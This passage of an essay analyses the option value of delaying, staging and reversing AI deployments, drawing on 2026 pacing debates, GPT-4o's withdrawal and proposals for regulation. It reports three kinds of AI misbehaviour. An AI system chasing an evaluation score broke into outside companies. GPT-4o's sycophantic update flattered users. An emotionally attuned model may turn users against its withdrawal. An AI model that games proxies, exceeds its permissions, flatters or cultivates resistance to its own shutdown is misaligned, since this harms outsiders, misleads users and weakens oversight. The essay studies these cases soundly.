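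Tewari, who works at a venture investor, offers no data on how much real pilots teach. In the model, a pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone isn't reason enough to run one. Real pilots often measure whether staff like a system and whether it saves time. Such a pilot could build plenty of useful skill and still miss a value error, so the developer has to decide beforehand which errors to look for and how they would appear.

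### Staged release and the pauses of 2026

In a staged release, such as that of GLM-5.3, the developer takes the most reversible steps first and leaves time to study the results before each expansion.

How large each stage should be depends on how long errors take to appear. Suppose an error takes three months to appear. If the number of users doubles every month, eight times as many people will be using the system by the time anyone notices. If it doubles every year, the increase will be only about 19 per cent. A developer who wants to limit that increase to a factor of two should let the number of users double no faster than once every three months. Setting the pace by how quickly the developer can review test results would be a mistake if the harm takes longer to emerge.

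In 2026 the argument about pace moved from deployment to the development of new models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a certain level of capability. In July, an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The system was pursuing a proxy objective, a test score, and caused harm outside the test. Testing a capable system can therefore be a form of deployment, with irreversible effects.

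In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down before such incidents force a pause. He wrote that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision; the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work, and that its current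 models remain available.

The delay buys time for repair more than for learning about a finished system, so it is closest to the version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in which a bad technology can become good. Amodei still opposes a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping would be infeasible and would sacrifice great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. (The costs of losing a lead appear in "Checking whether waiting closes other options".)

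The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results, which are medians of wide ranges.

| Measure | Postpones full automation of AI research by | Postpones automation of nearly all white-collar work by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
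| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same modelling, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the next training run can start later but with better methods. A waiting period delays progress more because it applies to every new model and interrupts the use of each one to help build the next. Anthropic has committed to the 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days that an agency could lengthen substantially, which would make it more like an adaptive speed limit.

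Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since Amodei compares the delay with the company's lead, while Lifland estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive. How much safer the next model will be depends on what the staff achieve in that time, which neither figure measures. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, so on that view six weeks is far too short whatever the staff achieve.

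Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, suggests that how developers use their time can matter more than how much of it they have. The model adapts an AI Futures Project scenario in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts that chance to 51 per cent without slowing capability research. The best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. Slowing capability research gives safety work more time, but it also adds months at each dangerous level of capability. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption, and slowing capability research helps more when regulators are willing to accept larger cuts in service to customers.

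Voluntary delays are also hard for outsiders to check. After earlier, temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. An independent evaluator could check this by comparing the company's use of computing power with its earlier plans. It would also help if Anthropic said publicly, before January, which results would lead it to extend the delay.

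## Testing whether a correction would be made

A correction option has value only if someone notices the error, can act on it, wants to act, and then chooses something better. In the running example, waiting to learn adds at most 26 and loses 4 in the first period. If the four conditions are independent and each holds 80 per cent of the time, all four hold 41 per cent of the time, and the 26 falls to about 10.7. If each holds less than about 63 per cent of the time, the option is worth less than the 4 lost by waiting.

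The conditions for correcting an AI can differ greatly, even for the same model. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o, which was for a long time the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The company tried to withdraw the model itself that August, but doing so took six months.

### Noticing the error

The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its written principles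 already discouraged sycophancy, so the error lay in the rewards meant to put them into practice.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive user results, and later described this as "the wrong call".

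The user trial was poorly suited to finding this error because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. A developer should include at least one measure that wasn't used in training. But a better measure would not have been enough here, since the testers had noticed something and the launch went ahead despite their doubts.

A developer can test this condition by secretly putting a model with a known flaw through the normal launch process and seeing whether anyone blocks it. This tests the decision as well as the measurements. The developer needs many trials to show that the process is reliable. Even if reviewers catch ten out of ten planted flaws, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26 per cent, and real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones.

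### Being able to act

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company quickly removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

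This was fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people. Noticing the error took about three days and reversing it took one, so faster detection could have saved more time than faster reversal.

The reversal was easy because OpenAI controlled the model's weights and had kept the earlier version, and nobody had had time to build on the new one. A developer can test for these advantages by rehearsing a rollback on part of its live service and timing it. The rehearsal should include other companies' software, because a developer that tested only its own chatbot would miss customers who don't know which model they depend on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that their plugins may run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. OpenAI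 is due to remove both models from its API, the interface through which other software uses them, on 14 January 2027.

### Wanting to act

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the removal within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, as ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* reports.

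Many users were attached to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep it and finds signs of a relationship, such as companionship, in 402 of them. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who described the old model as a friend and "cried all morning" when it went. Other people relied on GPT-4o for work, and paying customers objected to losing the right to choose their tools.

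On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had given newer models the warmth and creative help that people missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, given ChatGPT's size. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some started building their own versions.

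This time the withdrawal went ahead, but the campaign continued. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 of the campaign's posts by theme. Nearly a tenth concern users' rights and how companies should govern AI, and others complain about notice periods and the lack of adequate replacements. In October 2026 a campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the retired model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. If OpenAI agreed, it would lose the ability to withdraw a model that had already been hard to withdraw.

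The August episode is weaker evidence about correcting errors than it may seem, because OpenAI was replacing an old product and the GPT-4o it brought back was not the April version. Some users had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o, so restoring it may have corrected a badly handled launch. Even so, the company gave in within a day. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized to be emotionally in tune with users can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If OpenAI had been withdrawing GPT-4o to correct a subtle value error, it would have faced many of the same protests. More than users' disappointment could be at stake. *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a Canadian mother is suing OpenAI over her daughter's death and alleges that the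 company rushed the model out without proper testing.

In April users had been using the update for a few days, but by August they had been using GPT-4o for more than a year. Their dependence on it had made a technically simple reversal socially hard (see "Assessing how reversible a deployment is"). A developer can measure this by withdrawing a system from a small group of users for a few weeks, with warning and help for anyone who relies on it emotionally. It should record how many people complain or cancel and, above all, whether managers end the trial early. It should also repeat the trial as the system spreads, because an easy withdrawal in the first month is weak evidence that withdrawal will be easy in the second year.

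### Choosing better

Someone who notices an error and is willing to act can still make things worse. A developer might respond to complaints about flattery by making a model so blunt that people stop asking it about their health. The developer can test whether its decision-makers would choose well by showing them the evidence from past launches, with the outcomes removed, and seeing whether they choose better than a simple rule such as "keep the previous version".

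Using a system may also change people's standards. Suppose regular users and people who have never used the system judge the same sample of its answers, and the regular users approve of far more. They may have learned what the system is good for, or they may have grown used to being flattered. The developer can help tell these explanations apart by including answers with known errors in the sample. If regular users also miss more errors, their approval is a poor reason to keep the system.

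### When people need the option most

All four tests assume that the people who make the correction will be about as capable and well-meaning as they are today. A serious value error could change that. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the inhabitants of a truly terrible future would probably have neither the power nor the motivation to stop it. The post is responding to the claim that humanity should make sure it survives, even if it is unsure whether its future will be good, because survivors can always change course.

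Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the post quotes, argue that most expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse choices than people today. Lukas Gloor adds that if thoughtful altruists end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures. On this view, the option to correct exists mainly in futures where little correction is needed.

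In the running example, full deployment with the wrong values yields −200 on average, but that average might combine two kinds of error. Suppose there is a 9 per cent chance of a mild error, which yields 100 less than restricted deployment, and a 1 per cent chance of a severe one, which yields 1,700 less. The option to correct is still worth 9 + 17 = 26 if people always use it. But suppose they would correct 95 per cent of mild errors and only 10 per cent of severe ones, because a severe error also weakens the people who should respond. They would then correct 86.5 per cent of errors overall. Multiplying 26 by that rate gives 22.5, but the option is actually worth 8.55 + 1.7, or about 10.3. A developer with a good record of fixing small errors can therefore greatly overestimate the option's value.

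Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because later generations will know more. A reader of the post objected that its title would lead people to dismiss option value in general, when the argument concerns only extinction. The objection is fair, and it matters for AI because most deployments leave courts, competitors and many unaffected people able to respond. The argument applies best to systems that influence the people who would correct them, as a companion chatbot does. It is safer to let people who depend little on such a system decide whether it keeps running, and to make permission to run it expire unless they renew it. The permission then ends even if everyone has lost the will to act, although people could still renew it without reviewing the system.

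### A long period of reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted a much larger remedy called the *long reflection*. In Ord's account, humanity would first make the risk of destroying itself very low. It would then spend centuries or more working out what is valuable, and only then take irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. In an interview, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is almost no time if humanity lasts for billions of years. He pointed out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious, so people today have probably made errors as bad.

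The long reflection is meant to secure the conditions disputed in the extinction debate, by ensuring that the people who hold the option are safe, patient and better informed before they use it. The main doubt is whether anyone could reach it without first making the choices it is supposed to examine. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, which could itself be irreversible. Any group that expected others to break the pause would also have a reason to break it first. Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer to find, since some good values may exclude others.

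Robin Hanson objects to the amount of control a long reflection would require. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that many small, connected choices add up within decades to changes that are too expensive to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something like a world government. People would get used to a static world, and the pause might last forever if a small group could veto ending it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting material progress could damage people's ability to reason and to make moral progress.

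One participant in the discussion of Hanson's article replied that a long reflection could allow many changes that are merely hard to reverse, and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another answered that it is unclear whether anything besides extinction would then count as irreversible. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. His provisional list of features includes keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and helping better arguments win over time. Viatopia doesn't require a standstill, so it avoids Hanson's worst case, but the essay leaves open how to bring these conditions about.

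A developer can use the idea on a smaller scale, without a world government, by setting aside a fixed period of a few months for outside debate before one irreversible step, such as releasing a model's weights.

### The power to corrupt

A reader of the post on option value remarked that the argument works best for the person whose options stay open. Everyone else has to trust that person. The access that lets a developer retrain a model whose values are wrong also lets a dishonest employee, a thief or a government retrain one whose values are right.

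In the running example, suppose that misusing a power to rewrite the system turns a sound system worth 100 into a harmful one worth −200. There is a 90 per cent chance that the system is sound, so if the probability of misuse is $m$, the expected loss is $0.9 \times 300 \times m$, or $270m$. This exceeds the 26 that correction is worth if $m$ is above about 10 per cent. A power only to stop expansion is much safer, because misusing it leaves a sound system in restricted deployment, worth 60. The expected loss is then $36m$, which stays below 26 unless $m$ is above about 72 per cent. A developer could therefore allow several people to stop a system alone, but require many to agree before anyone changes its values.

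Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that the US Department of War appears to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. But in a real emergency, people might want a government to be able to cut off an AI company or make it change a model.

### Preparing governments to act

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. Their essay makes four assumptions:

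1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the AI exists.

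An online preview of Winter and Bullock's essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of such AI will probably outweigh its risks. The argument for preparation doesn't depend on it, since a government that expected more harm than good would have at least as much reason to prepare. But the assumption helps explain why Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules now.

Most of the proposed measures would improve a government's chances of noticing a problem. Companies would publish some safety information and report more sensitive details privately, and auditors would check both. The law would protect employees who reveal serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would test models themselves, hire more experts and share information with allies. They would also help companies protect model weights from theft, because a government can't control a stolen model.

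Other measures make it easier to act. Rules could take effect only when a specified event occurs, and regulators could update key definitions without new legislation, since these can quickly become outdated. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to wait before overriding state AI laws, because Congress would probably not reverse a broad ban on them.

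They accept that a government with more power to regulate may use it too early or abuse it, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list, favour oversight by elected bodies, and suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers or that everyone will agree on when to regulate.

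The best criticism of the plan, from a reader at AI Frontiers, addresses that last admission: "A million small automated decisions never send the memo". An AI system might rank one applicant 47th instead of 12th, or price one loan 0.4 per cent higher. Nobody sues over any single decision, and the results become the baseline for the next model. Another reader wants systems whose design makes unauthorized actions impossible. This would help against theft or sabotage, but it would not stop a hiring system from ranking applicants slightly wrongly, because the system is authorized to rank them.

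Gradual harm is easier to find by comparing large groups. Suppose a hiring system cuts the share of career-changers who get an interview from 10 to 9 per cent. No applicant could tell, but comparing about 13,500 career-changers ranked by the system with the same number ranked by people using the old method would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. This works only if some employers still use the old method and someone has decided in advance how large a difference should lead to action.

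A more basic problem is that preparing to regulate does not keep a deployment reversible. In the running example, even perfect information does not help if it arrives after a full deployment that nobody can undo. Winter and Bullock's measures therefore need to be combined with some limit on irreversible steps, which a rule with a preset trigger could provide.

### A checklist before deployment

Before each expansion, a developer should be able to show an outsider four things.

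1. A named decision-maker. One person, with a deputy, has the authority to stop the system without anyone's permission, and their pay doesn't depend on how many people use it. In April 2025 the testers who had doubts didn't have this authority.
2. A trigger fixed in advance. For example, expansion stops if independent reviewers find flattery in more than 5 per cent of a random sample of answers. At least one trigger should track slow changes by comparing users with similar people who don't use the system. Anyone who overrides a trigger has to publish their reasons. As with time-consistent speed limits (see "Setting the pace of deployment"), it should be a rule the developer will still want to follow when the time comes.
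3. A rehearsed rollback. The developer has recently withdrawn the system from part of its live service, including some business customers, and recorded how long this took and who objected. After GPT-4o, the plan should also cover what to tell users, how much notice to give them and what to offer instead.
4. A kept fallback. The previous model still runs, or staff still do the work by the old method often enough to take it over next week. The fallback needs its own end date, agreed with its users, so that it doesn't become the next system nobody can withdraw.
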